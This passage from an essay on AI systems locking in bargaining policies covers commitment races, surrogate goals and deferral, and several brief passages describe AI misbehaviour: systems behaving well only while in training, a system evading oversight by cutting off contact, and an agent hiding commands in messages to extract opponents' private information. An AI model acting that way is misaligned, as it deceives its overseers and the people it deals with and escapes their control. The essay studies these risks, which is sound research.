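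Hammond and colleagues make the stronger general claim that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes. In one experiment, they trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although both models had the same aim, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small, used old models (versions of GPT-3.5) and involved no bargaining, so it supports only the claim that good aims do not guarantee compatible policies.

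### Why human overseers might not stop it

An intent-aligned system should check with its overseer before doing anything irreversible, especially starting a war, so there is good reason to expect alignment to help. But Clifton and colleagues describe several ways a catastrophe could still happen.

The system may already be locked into a design that cannot solve the problems that lead to conflict. For example, a developer might choose a design that is hard for outsiders to inspect because it is faster to build. If a later dispute depends on whether a rival can verify the system's promise, the overseer can still give advice but can no longer make the system verifiable.

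AI systems could also corrupt their overseers' preferences without intending to. An overseer who has spent months taking advice from a system might come to see its demands as the only fair ones, and then approve a conflict they would once have rejected. The definition of endorsement therefore depends on what the overseer would have accepted on reflection when the system was deployed. Finally, a catastrophe could leave overseers unable to correct a system that is acting on a misunderstanding.

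Sometimes an overseer is present but does not stop the system's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system misidentified a British plane and shot it down, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. Misidentifying an aircraft is a simpler mistake than choosing a bad bargaining policy, and probably an easier one to spot.

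Alice's owner may also give up the right to be consulted, so that Bob cannot count on the owner to back down. That could be the owner's last decision about the conflict, made long before anyone knows whether Bob has made a similar one.

### If alignment fails

The series also considers systems that do not share their developers' goals. Teaching such a system a sophisticated approach to bargaining would be hard, but Clifton and colleagues think cruder influences on its character might survive.

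In one thought experiment, two AI systems each guard a vault, and their developers repeatedly keep whichever system scores higher. Because a system can win by lowering the other's score, this process may favour spite. The developers could stop scoring the systems against each other even if they didn't know whether the systems report honestly or what goals they have acquired. They would have to do this early, before the systems learned to behave well only because they understood that they were in training.

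Two directions for research have been tentatively singled out. The first is how to keep intent-aligned systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions, and the second is where conflict-seeking preferences come from. A system that develops spiteful preferences against its developers' wishes is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the second direction overlaps with alignment research, but the first matters even when a system has the right goals.

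### How this differs from Fearon's account of war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce, and avoid the costs. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from finding such a deal.

An invented example shows how his answer works. Alice and Bob dispute 100 units, and the winner of a war would take everything. Alice has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. War would leave Alice with 40 units on average and Bob with 20, so both would prefer any division that gives Alice between 40 and 80.

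Fearon thought private information could prevent a deal. Suppose Bob wrongly believes Alice has only a 10% chance of winning. He then expects 70 units from a war, while Alice still expects 40, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. She could tell him that she is strong, but she would have a reason to say that even if she were weak.

His other main explanation is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. Suppose everyone knows that Alice's chance of winning will fall to 10% next year. Bob would then be willing to leave her at most 30, and he cannot credibly promise more. She does better by attacking now and expecting 40. Hammond and colleagues mention a hypothesis of this form about the First World War, in which Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise to limit its expansion.

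Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in return.

Locked-in demands can cause a war even without these obstacles. Alice and Bob agree that she has a 60% chance of winning, her chance will not change, and they can make any bargain binding. But Alice has already locked in a demand for 70, and Bob a demand for 50. Each demand would leave the other side better off than war, but together they add up to 120, so the two fight. Alice expects 40 from the war, though conceding would have given her 50, and Bob expects 20, though conceding would have given him 30.

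Clifton lists this as miscoordination, separately from private information and the inability to commit. Fearon used "private information" to mean facts about strength and resolve that a party already knows when it starts to bargain. Bob's demand is not private information in this sense if he and Alice choose their demands at the same moment, because neither has a decision to disclose yet. The distinction is less clear if Bob has already committed and Alice has not yet heard.

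The practical difference is in the remedies. If Bob could bind himself to keep this year's bargain, Alice would have no reason to attack before he grew stronger. But the same ability would let both of them lock in incompatible demands. Clifton warns that improving AI systems' ability to commit could increase this risk, and that threats might become more common as they became more credible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. States in that position would need a greater ability to bind themselves.

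Students of war are nevertheless familiar with commitments that go too far. Schelling described them in the 1950s, and the lecture *The Causes of War* covers strategic pre-commitment in bargaining alongside preventive war. AI might newly allow a party to bind itself completely and quickly, with nobody left who can relent.

### Would a bargaining policy last as long as a set of values?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how an institution run by AI systems could keep the same goals for a very long time. It could store a precise description of its goals in many places and use digital error correction to keep the copies from changing. When a new situation arose, it could start a fresh copy of an early AI system and ask for its judgement. It could also run many systems with slightly different histories and follow the majority. In an extreme case, it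 could keep its systems away from any argument that might change their values.

These methods would also preserve a bargaining policy, including its mistakes. If an early system had a poor idea of what counts as a threat, an institution that kept consulting it would get the same poor answer each time.

However, a bargaining policy has less protection against outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could last for millions of years, but they assume that it has uncontested military and economic power. An agent bargaining with a serious rival does not have such power, and the rival may destroy it or find a way around its policy. A locked-in policy also often leaves the outcome more open than locked-in values do, since the same demand for 60 brings a peaceful settlement with one counterpart and a war with another.

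A bargaining policy can cause a disaster without lasting for millions of years or having bad values behind it. A single dominant institution with terrible goals could ruin the future without ever meeting a rival. Two parties with permanently different goals could still trade peacefully as long as their bargaining policies stayed flexible.

Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They suggest that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. That reluctance may be weaker in bargaining, where the advantage comes from being unable to change one's mind.

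### Would progress, dominance or better alignment remove the risk?

Some people see the problem as a lack of competence that progress will cure, and progress could certainly help with Fearon's causes of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a country that could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but may refuse because they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. In the paper's model, each side has a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device is committed to the same arrangement. The paper proves that with such devices, efficient outcomes can be equilibria even when the parties start with private information.

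Their theorem does not determine which equilibrium the parties will choose. In the basic construction, each device cooperates if the other is the one it was built to recognize and punishes otherwise. If Alice submits a device built for a 60–40 split and Bob submits one built for 40–60, the devices will punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that can cooperate without matching exactly, but those programs must still be designed for compatible outcomes.

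Progress might help with this too. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first commitments clash try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that one fails. But a system under competitive pressure may not have time to build such safeguards, since making a successor more transparent could mean falling behind a rival. The only way to verify a very complex system may also be to simulate it, which would take a lot of computation. The objection is therefore stronger for systems that have had time to mature than for the early systems that the argument is mainly about.

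Another objection, which is largely right, is that the risk disappears if one actor dominates. An actor with no serious rival has nobody to fight a catastrophic war with, apart from alien civilisations, which Finnveden and colleagues list as an exception. But several actors might bargain or fight before one of them becomes dominant, and dominance is not obviously a safer goal. *The Polarity Problem* notes that in a world with many superintelligent systems, humanity might survive even if only some of them were aligned. But it also warns that people could become civilian casualties in a long war between such systems, even if many of them were aligned. The importance of locked-in bargaining policies therefore depends heavily on how likely power is to stay divided.

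A third objection is that this risk is a form of misalignment. It is under a broad definition, on which an aligned system never does anything its principals would consider catastrophic, because a system that blunders into war would then be misaligned. Hammond and colleagues use a narrower definition, on which an aligned system acts according to its principal's values and preferences. They add that most AI safety research has focused on one system at a time, often with one human. Adopting the broad definition would not by itself lead anyone to study how two systems bargain.

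The objection is right that this risk is connected to misalignment. Alignment may not be enough to prevent it, but some of the remedies depend on alignment. For example, Clifton proposes a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments human overseers should encourage or discourage in their systems. It would be of little use unless the systems tried to follow the overseers' guidance.

### A risk without a probability

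No one can give a well-founded estimate of how likely this kind of conflict is. Clifton and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses are large enough to deserve attention. They expect most disagreement about the value of work on this risk to be about quantities, such as the likelihood and scale of the conflicts.

A rough calculation shows how widely estimates of this risk could differ. A catastrophe happens only if power is divided among several actors, some of them can bind themselves early, their policies are incompatible, and no safeguard rescues them. Someone who gives each step a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of about 0.8%, while someone who gives each step 70% gets 24%. Nobody has the evidence to show that either estimate is unreasonable.

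Experiments have so far tested only milder problems. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even when peaceful options were available. In another 2024 test, models had to share resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These were early models, and none could lock in a policy. The results are a reason to run better tests, but they provide little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

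The missing estimate doesn't affect whether the risk is distinct, because two dangers can have different causes whatever their probabilities. But it weakens any claim that work on this risk should take priority over other AI safety work.

### Threats that someone carries out

Some people give this risk high priority even if its probability is low, because they are especially concerned about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Clifton and colleagues say the case for work on AGI conflict seems stronger for people with this concern. They also note that preventing conflict between misaligned systems could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely.

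Threats explain much of this concern. War mostly destroys things the parties want, so if Alice cares only about her share of 100 units, the worst it can do is leave her with nothing. But a threat can target whatever she most wants to prevent. If she cares about suffering, Bob could threaten to create it, which could be worse for her than having nothing, and how much worse would depend on his resources.

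Bob would usually prefer that she give in. But suppose he has bound himself to carry out the threat if she refuses, and she has bound herself to refuse all threats so that nobody will bother to make them. Each policy has an understandable purpose, but together they produce the suffering, and neither side gains anything from it.

Aligning AI systems with human values could make this danger worse in one respect, because a system that cares about people gives an extortionist a reason to threaten them. Clifton mentions surrogate goals as a possible protection. An AI system with a surrogate goal would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its overseer values. If Bob made the harmless threat instead and carried it out, nobody would suffer.

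## How might developers or AI systems lock in a bargaining policy by accident?

A developer can settle how an AI system will bargain without thinking about bargaining. The developer might write a safety rule or choose a training method for some other reason, and only learn which bargaining options this ruled out when a dispute begins. An AI system can make a similar mistake by committing in a hurry or delegating carelessly.

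A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk is especially concerned about SPI lock-out, in which an early decision rules out an SPI or removes the other side's reason to take part in one.

### A crude commitment made in a hurry

The Center's research agenda gives an example of how crude a commitment could be. Two agents are negotiating over which values to give a successor, and each will attempt a takeover if they fail to agree. One plans to demand a 50% share whatever happens. The other plans to demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. If both commit, the device goes off. Both would have preferred a struggle for power without the device, but neither plan includes that option.

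Some bargaining agents today also follow short, fixed rules. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent that takes turns with an opponent proposing how to divide a pot. It starts from the share that game theory assigns to the proposer, which depends on how much each side loses by waiting. If each loses 10% of the pot's value per round and there is no known final round, the proposer's share is about 53%. Fixed limits then override the theory, keeping the cap on the agent's demand between 52% and 80% of the pot. The agent offers humans at least 37% and other AI agents at least 26%, because people often reject lopsided splits even when refusing costs them money.

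The designers can change these numbers, so nothing is locked in. But the numbers depend on who the designers expected the agent to meet. If the numbers were permanent, the agent would keep making lower offers to AI agents than to people, even if AI agents became more likely than people to refuse.

People can also talk an agent into a hasty decision. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent running a shop to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. That agent was too yielding, and wars start from the opposite fault. But an agent this easy to persuade might, if it could also bind itself, make a threat or concession that nobody could withdraw.

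### Instructions that nobody can recall

Subagents can clash in the same way as the two successors that each demanded 60%. If Alice has made her subagents' instructions irrevocable and then learns that Bob's are incompatible, she can't change hers even if she wants to. Her mistake was not planning for this situation, for example by requiring her subagents to check with her before starting a fight.

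Developers already face a mild version of this problem in ordinary commerce. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was preparing negotiation norms for its agents. The company wanted to work out when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how much it should distrust the other side's AI. One option was a document signed by the user, stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

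If the other side could read such a document, the agent could point to it as proof that it is not allowed to concede. The user could still replace the document, so this would not be lock-in, but it would come much closer if users found they got better deals by giving up the right to replace it.

Anthropic's own experiments suggest that agents should check with their users before making important commitments. In Project Deal, Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, with no human intervention during the negotiations, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after a five-minute chat with each participant. The agents' rankings of the books matched their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered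 this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

Users may also fail to notice that an agent bargains badly. In Project Deal, Opus 4.5 bargained for some employees, while a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, bargained for others without their knowing it. Clubic reports that Opus agents sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7. If people cannot see an agent's weakness in small trades, they may not correct it before they rely on the same agent for something larger.

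Instructions also had less influence than the choice of model. In Project Swap, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book. The ruthless instructions raised an agent's score by 0.02 points, compared with 0.12 for running on Opus instead of Haiku. This suggests that an agent's instructions are a poor predictor of how a negotiation will go. However, the scores measure how well the agents did for their users, so they don't show that the models would ignore a firm limit on what to accept.

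An agent may not even keep following a fixed instruction. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents got its opponents to reveal private information by hiding commands in its messages. If Alice's subagents were vulnerable to such commands, Bob might be able to change their behaviour after Alice had lost the power to do so.

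### A safety rule with an unforeseen effect

Developers have good reason to forbid an AI system from changing its own values. A system that could rewrite its goals might drop the ones its developers instilled, and requiring human approval for changes seems to leave enough flexibility for unusual cases.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explains how this rule could backfire. Suppose a war between AI systems kills everyone who could give approval. A surviving system might still face threats from a rival and want to adopt a surrogate goal to draw those threats towards something harmless. Its developers would probably have agreed, but the rule still requires their approval, so the system can never make the change.

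A rule against changing an AI system's values can therefore also restrict how it bargains. Some of the most useful commitments the system could make involve changing what it cares about, and the rule prohibits all of them. The developers in the example ruled out surrogate goals by accident, having hardly thought about them.

The Center suggests an exception for when the change is a surrogate goal and the system cannot reach any humans. It expects this to add very little risk of misalignment, which may be true if the exception is well written. But the system itself would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether humans are out of reach. A system seeking more freedom could misjudge either one in its own favour, or cut off contact on purpose. Developers could reduce this risk by describing the permitted change precisely while people are still available to review it.

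The Center plans to collect more such scenarios and turn them into a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems. It acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from broad pressures such as commitment races.

### Training that changes how a system reasons about its copies

Training can also influence how a system bargains without anyone writing a rule. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, tests whether reinforcement learning can change a model's views on decision theory. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

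The researchers wrote 32 prompts in which Kimi played a Prisoner's Dilemma against another copy of itself that had received the same prompt. In one, two market vendors choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points (10 in some prompts) and the other loses 1. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

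For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers. They scored each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. The table shows why this rewards defection in the version where a lone defector gets 2 points.

| Answers that cooperate, out of 16 | Average score of a cooperator | Average score of a defector | Group average |
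|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A defector always scores 1.13 points more than a cooperator in the same group, so training makes defection more likely at every stage, and the group's average falls. A group of cooperators earns far more than a group of defectors, but the method never compares the two because it measures each answer only against others in its own group.

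Subtracting the group average mainly reduces noise, and other standard methods also favor causal decision theory, as commenters on the post point out. The underlying cause is that all these methods reward the action that does best while the other copies' choices stay fixed, which is how causal decision theory evaluates an action. The post cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in a broad class of such settings, certain learning agents can settle only on policies characteristic of causal decision theory.

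Training lasted 70 steps, by which point Kimi's behaviour had stopped changing. In the sample answers to the vendor prompt, Kimi at first reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, so it held its price. By the end of training, it reasoned that slashing its price was better whatever the copy did.

More surprisingly, the training also changed what Kimi said outside these games. When asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to choose the causal theory, over 1,000 samples. On DTBench, a benchmark with 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only causal decision theory supports, while 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had originally favoured only the evidential theory. Just 3 of the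 24 questions involved a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies, so the effect had spread beyond the situation Kimi had trained on.

The researchers chose a very simplified setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think a company is very unlikely to train a commercial model on games that resemble this one so closely. Ordinary training with several agents might create a similar pressure over a much longer period, but the pressure could also be much weaker and noisier. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in production training, and they don't know how best to counter it. They say that training a model directly towards the desired attitudes might easily override the effect.

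The shift also does not appear to have reached today's leading models. When the researchers put the same open question to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both chose functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory, in 100 out of 100 samples. One commenter doubted that such answers reveal a stable preference, since a model may just be giving the answer that people who ask about decision theory are likely to favour. Kimi's answers varied with the wording. After training, it said in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin was irrational, up from none. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where cooperation is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never said yes.

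A company could avoid rewarding defection by scoring copies on their combined result. In the version where a lone defector gets 2 points, two cooperators get 2 points in total, a mixed pair gets 1, and two defectors get 0. This works less well when a lone defector gets 10 points, because a mixed pair then gets 9 in total, more than two cooperators do. Companies that want their agents to work together have a commercial reason to use team scores, but that gives them no direct reason to teach the agents to cooperate with a rival company's agents.

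The experiment did not test bargaining, and the same training might affect bargaining differently. In the earlier illustration, where each side loses 950 units when two commitments clash, committing is worthwhile only if fewer than 1% of the other copies commit. If exactly 1% commit, about one in seven groups of 16 would contain a single committer, which would gain from committing. About one group in a hundred would contain a clash, with losses large enough to balance the more frequent small gains. But some training methods rescale every group's scores to the same spread, which would shrink the penalty for clashing and let committing become more common.

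It is also unclear whether a shift towards causal decision theory would be bad overall. The researchers suggest that AI agents inside a company may be more likely to come into conflict if they reason causally, and that such agents miss ways of cooperating that could prevent the worst outcomes. But the researchers also note that causal reasoning might make it harder for misaligned systems to carry out some plans for seizing power.

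The change to Kimi is an example of path dependence, not lock-in, because it can be reversed. The researchers trained a small set of additional parameters, which anyone running the model can leave out. The change would matter more if a company used such a model to help train the model's successors. It would become lock-in only if a person, or perhaps the model itself, made it impossible to reverse.

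### How current models commit and threaten

Language models can already make simple conditional commitments. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models play program games like Tennenholtz's, and the models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. In a population of models with cooperative, deceptive or purely self-interested objectives, play reached approximate program equilibria, in which no player gains much by switching to another program. But these were repeated games, so a model could replace a bad program in a later round.

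Agents have had difficulty reading each other's commitments correctly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which code analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The paper's own game uses a language model to interpret strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. Prose makes it easier to recognise that two promises to cooperate are similar, but leaves more room for disagreement about what a promise means. If an agent had irrevocably promised to punish "unfair" offers, which offers it punished would depend on how the interpreter understood that word.

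Researchers have also begun to study threats. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives rules for labelling threats and abandoned agreements in negotiations between AI agents. In its sample threat, an agent says it will take everything, which would cancel both sides' gains, unless its partner leaves it a stone. Merely warning that taking too much cancels the gains does not count as a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies how agents respond to subtle and aggressive threats, keeping the threats' severity and credibility the same.

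Nobody has yet reported an AI system permanently locking in a bargaining policy, by accident or on purpose. Nobody has documented a safety rule that prevented a peaceful settlement either, or two AI systems fighting because neither could withdraw its demand.

### Testing for careless commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for early signs of the problem in current models. Its 2026 agenda lists six failures to test for:

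- A model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one.
- It fails to suggest or use an SPI when doing so is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands what an SPI is, even after reading a definition.
- It understands the idea but makes a serious reasoning error, such as refusing an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
- It is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.
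- It makes a high-stakes decision without first looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations in which models delegate to subagents, and then to more elaborate simulations. The Center wants to find clear mistakes rather than judge a model's whole style of bargaining, partly because broad corrections could do harm. For instance, a model that learned to delay every commitment might delay the ones that prevent conflict. The Center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how well findings from current models will apply to later ones.

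Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions an early, brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely lock out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The published summary in DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a workflow, next steps and a rough standard for what counts as a clear failure, but gives no failure rates. The Center was still building a separate benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. Its staff's informal impression was that current models were mostly poor at such reasoning, even with plenty of background material. Progress has been slow partly because few people work on the subject. The Center's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the number at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers.

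## What is the case for deferral, and does it only postpone the problem?

A developer who binds an AI system's subagents to fixed demands decides how they will bargain earlier than necessary. Deferral leaves that decision to a successor, which may know more by the time it has to decide. The main argument for deferral is that a successor can still lock in a policy if its predecessor did not, but cannot undo one that its predecessor locked in.

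### The value of keeping an option

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and a fight would leave each with minus 50. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will demand 50 and a 10% chance that he will demand 60. If she locks in a demand for 50, she usually gets it but sometimes has to fight, so she averages 40. If she locks in a demand for 40, she gets 40. If she waits until she knows Bob's demand, she can demand 50 when he demands 50 and 40 when he demands 60, so she averages 49. With these invented numbers, waiting is worth 9 units to her.

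*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarises two classic results from economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to act differently later has a value of its own. Dixit and Pindyck added in 1994 that making an irreversible commitment is like exercising a financial option, because it uses up the freedom to choose later. Such a commitment should therefore be made only if it is worth more than the flexibility it removes.

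However, not every delay preserves an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, cites three requirements from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a real decision to make at the end. Alice's deferral could fail any of the three. A rival could pre-empt her, the delay could expose her to unlimited losses, or her company's training methods could shape her successor so strongly that it has no real decision left to make.

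The comparison with investment is also weak because Bob might change his behaviour if Alice waits, whereas a market doesn't react to one investor waiting. If Bob knew that Alice would adapt to whatever he asked for, he could demand 60 every time, and waiting would earn her no more than locking in 40.

Bargainers may also wait less than would be good for them as a group. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes people who can adopt a product, reject it or delay, and who learn by watching others. In equilibrium they may delay too long, because those who act early give the others useful information and get nothing in return. In a commitment race, an early mover gains by making the others worse off, which should make bargainers tend to commit too early instead. If so, developers can't rely on competing AI systems to defer as often as they should.

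### What a successor might know

A successor may know more about its counterparts. In the earlier example where each side lost 950 units in a clash, committing to 60 made sense only if the chance that the other side had also committed was below 1%. A developer guessing years ahead is unlikely to be able to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. A successor might have records of how its rival has bargained, or be able to inspect the rival.

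A wiser successor may also know more about fairness. If the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions conflict, it might find another principle that both sides accept. It might also learn that the two solutions agree in its own dispute.

Finally, deferral may give an agent better ways to commit. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might make some partial commitments early but wait to choose a complete policy until it has developed more advanced methods. Better interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, might let a rival verify the model's promises. Other software might keep an AI system's demands separate from a rule for renegotiating them after a clash. An agent that locks in its demands before such software exists may be unable to use that rule.

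Ideas about bargaining are still changing quickly, and locking in either of two recent proposals would have locked in its faults. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that researchers should rework an algorithm in a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, because it offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally and so leaves that side little to lose by bargaining harder. The fix looks simple, but the Center has not yet confirmed that it works formally. The 2025 proposal to destroy part of a rival's share turned out within days to have a potentially fatal flaw.

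This is the strongest evidence for deferral, although it concerns human theories, not the behaviour of AI systems. It also doesn't show that an agent should put off every commitment, because some protective measures may work only if they come first.

### Three forms of deferral

Alice can decline to make any commitment. This leaves her the most freedom, but Bob learns nothing about how she will eventually decide. Staying uncommitted also takes some effort, because ordinary training could settle how she decides even without a commitment.

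Alice can commit to a procedure for reaching an answer without committing to the answer itself. For example, she could promise to make no final demand until both sides can verify each other's policies, or agree to follow an arbitrator's ruling. Bob can then plan around the procedure.

Constitution-makers also defer decisions. In *Deciding not to Decide*, the legal scholars Ginsburg and Dixon examine "by law" clauses, which put a subject in the constitution but leave almost all the substance to future legislators. Drafters also defer questions by using vague language. These tools work within a state that has courts and a legislature, but two rival AI systems may have no equivalent of either.

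Alice can hand the decision to a named successor, such as a newer model, a group of humans or a jointly run institution. But if that successor's bargaining habits are known, choosing it may be close to choosing a demand.

Writers disagree about which decisions AI successors should receive. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* would have AI systems deal with urgent risks while preserving option value, and would keep humans in control of long-run questions such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would eventually give AI systems most high-stakes decisions, but sets six conditions:

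- strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming
- real aptitude for philosophy
- willingness to change their values in response to good reasons
- preferences that otherwise stay stable
- enough intelligence for the decisions they receive
- a good record on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company

A system could meet all six without anyone having tested how it bargains with a rival with different goals. Alice would need to add that test before handing over a bargaining policy.

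### Soares's advice to leave no fingerprints

The idea of leaving large questions to a better-placed decision-maker also applies outside bargaining. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, states it in general terms in his essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He imagines that a small group has to act to stop advanced AI from destroying the world. He thinks the group should remove the immediate danger, and with it the time pressure, before making any lasting decisions. It should then let some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth decide what the future will look like, rather than decide this itself.

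Soares asks readers to imagine the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. He says that a short period of reflection is better than a long one, provided the short one is enough. He is optimistic that people could find a good process once nobody was in danger of destroying the world the next day.

The essay is about values and the control of advanced AI, and its advice is harder to follow in a bargain. Soares's group ends the time pressure first and makes the lasting decisions afterwards. But Alice's time pressure comes from Bob, so unless she can overpower him, she may have to reach some agreement with him before either can safely slow down, which is what she wanted to postpone.

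One commenter, who strongly agreed with the essay, pointed out that preserving the future's freedom also preserves the possibility of torture. People who worry most about threats of suffering may therefore want to rule out some policies now, even if they would leave the division of resources to a successor.

### The postponement objection

When the successors take over, both sides will still want the 100 units. By then the resources may have grown, and the successors may be able to bind themselves more firmly or do each other more damage. On this view, deferral leaves the successors with a more dangerous version of the same dispute.

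Courts face a comparable risk when they put off a hard constitutional ruling. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) find such deferral in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia, but also warn that it may only postpone an inevitable conflict.

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, explains why more capable successors might be unable to escape the problem. He uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people prefer concerts by different composers, but each would rather attend the other's choice together than their own alone. If they choose separately, they may end up at different concerts. Greater intelligence doesn't settle whose preference should win. Torges argues that, for the same reason, a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev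 could still have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis peacefully.

The successors could try to agree on a principle first, but they may disagree about that too, a situation Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down". In the earlier example where Bob can use only 50 units, a debate about whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is correct is also a dispute over 16.7 units. If the two sides ask a judge to choose, each has a reason to prefer a judge who likes its own principle.

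Successors can also start with different beliefs. Suppose Alice's successor thinks its threat is credible and Bob's successor thinks the threat is a bluff. Torges points out that both starting beliefs may be reasonable, and that in machine learning they could depend on chance details of training, such as which opponents a system practised against. Experience may not remove the difference, because a system can explain a rival's behaviour in several ways.

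He does see a possible way out. Many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to look for a principle that both sides can accept, even if neither likes it best. But he sees no guarantee that training will favour this attitude, and developers may already have fixed preferences that rule it out.

Torges's argument shows that ability alone does not settle a distributional dispute, but it does not show that the successors will fail. People who disagree about money often agree on an arbitrator, partly because they cannot predict exactly how the arbitrator will rule. Successors could likewise agree on a procedure if its effects were uncertain enough. If they could predict every outcome, agreeing on the procedure would be as hard as settling the dispute directly.

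### How much worse can the later dispute be?

Postponing a risk can still be worthwhile if the later risk is smaller. A simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows what that requires. Suppose committing now leads to a loss L with probability q. Deferring costs l with probability w, because a rival may pre-empt Alice, and it leaves a later risk q′ of a loss L′. If Alice wants the lowest expected loss, she should defer when

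w·l + q′·L′ < q·L.

If committing now carries a 5% chance (q) of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 (L), the expected loss is 50. If waiting carries a 50% chance (w) of being pre-empted, with a loss of 20 (l), that risk adds an expected loss of 10. If successors would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 2%, whether deferral lowers the total expected loss depends on how much they have at stake.

| Later risk (q′) | Later loss (L′) | Expected cost of deferring | Expected cost of committing now | Better choice |
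|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 30 | 50 | Defer |
| 2% | 2,000 | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 2% | 3,000 | 70 | 50 | Commit |
| 1% | 3,000 | 40 | 50 | Defer |

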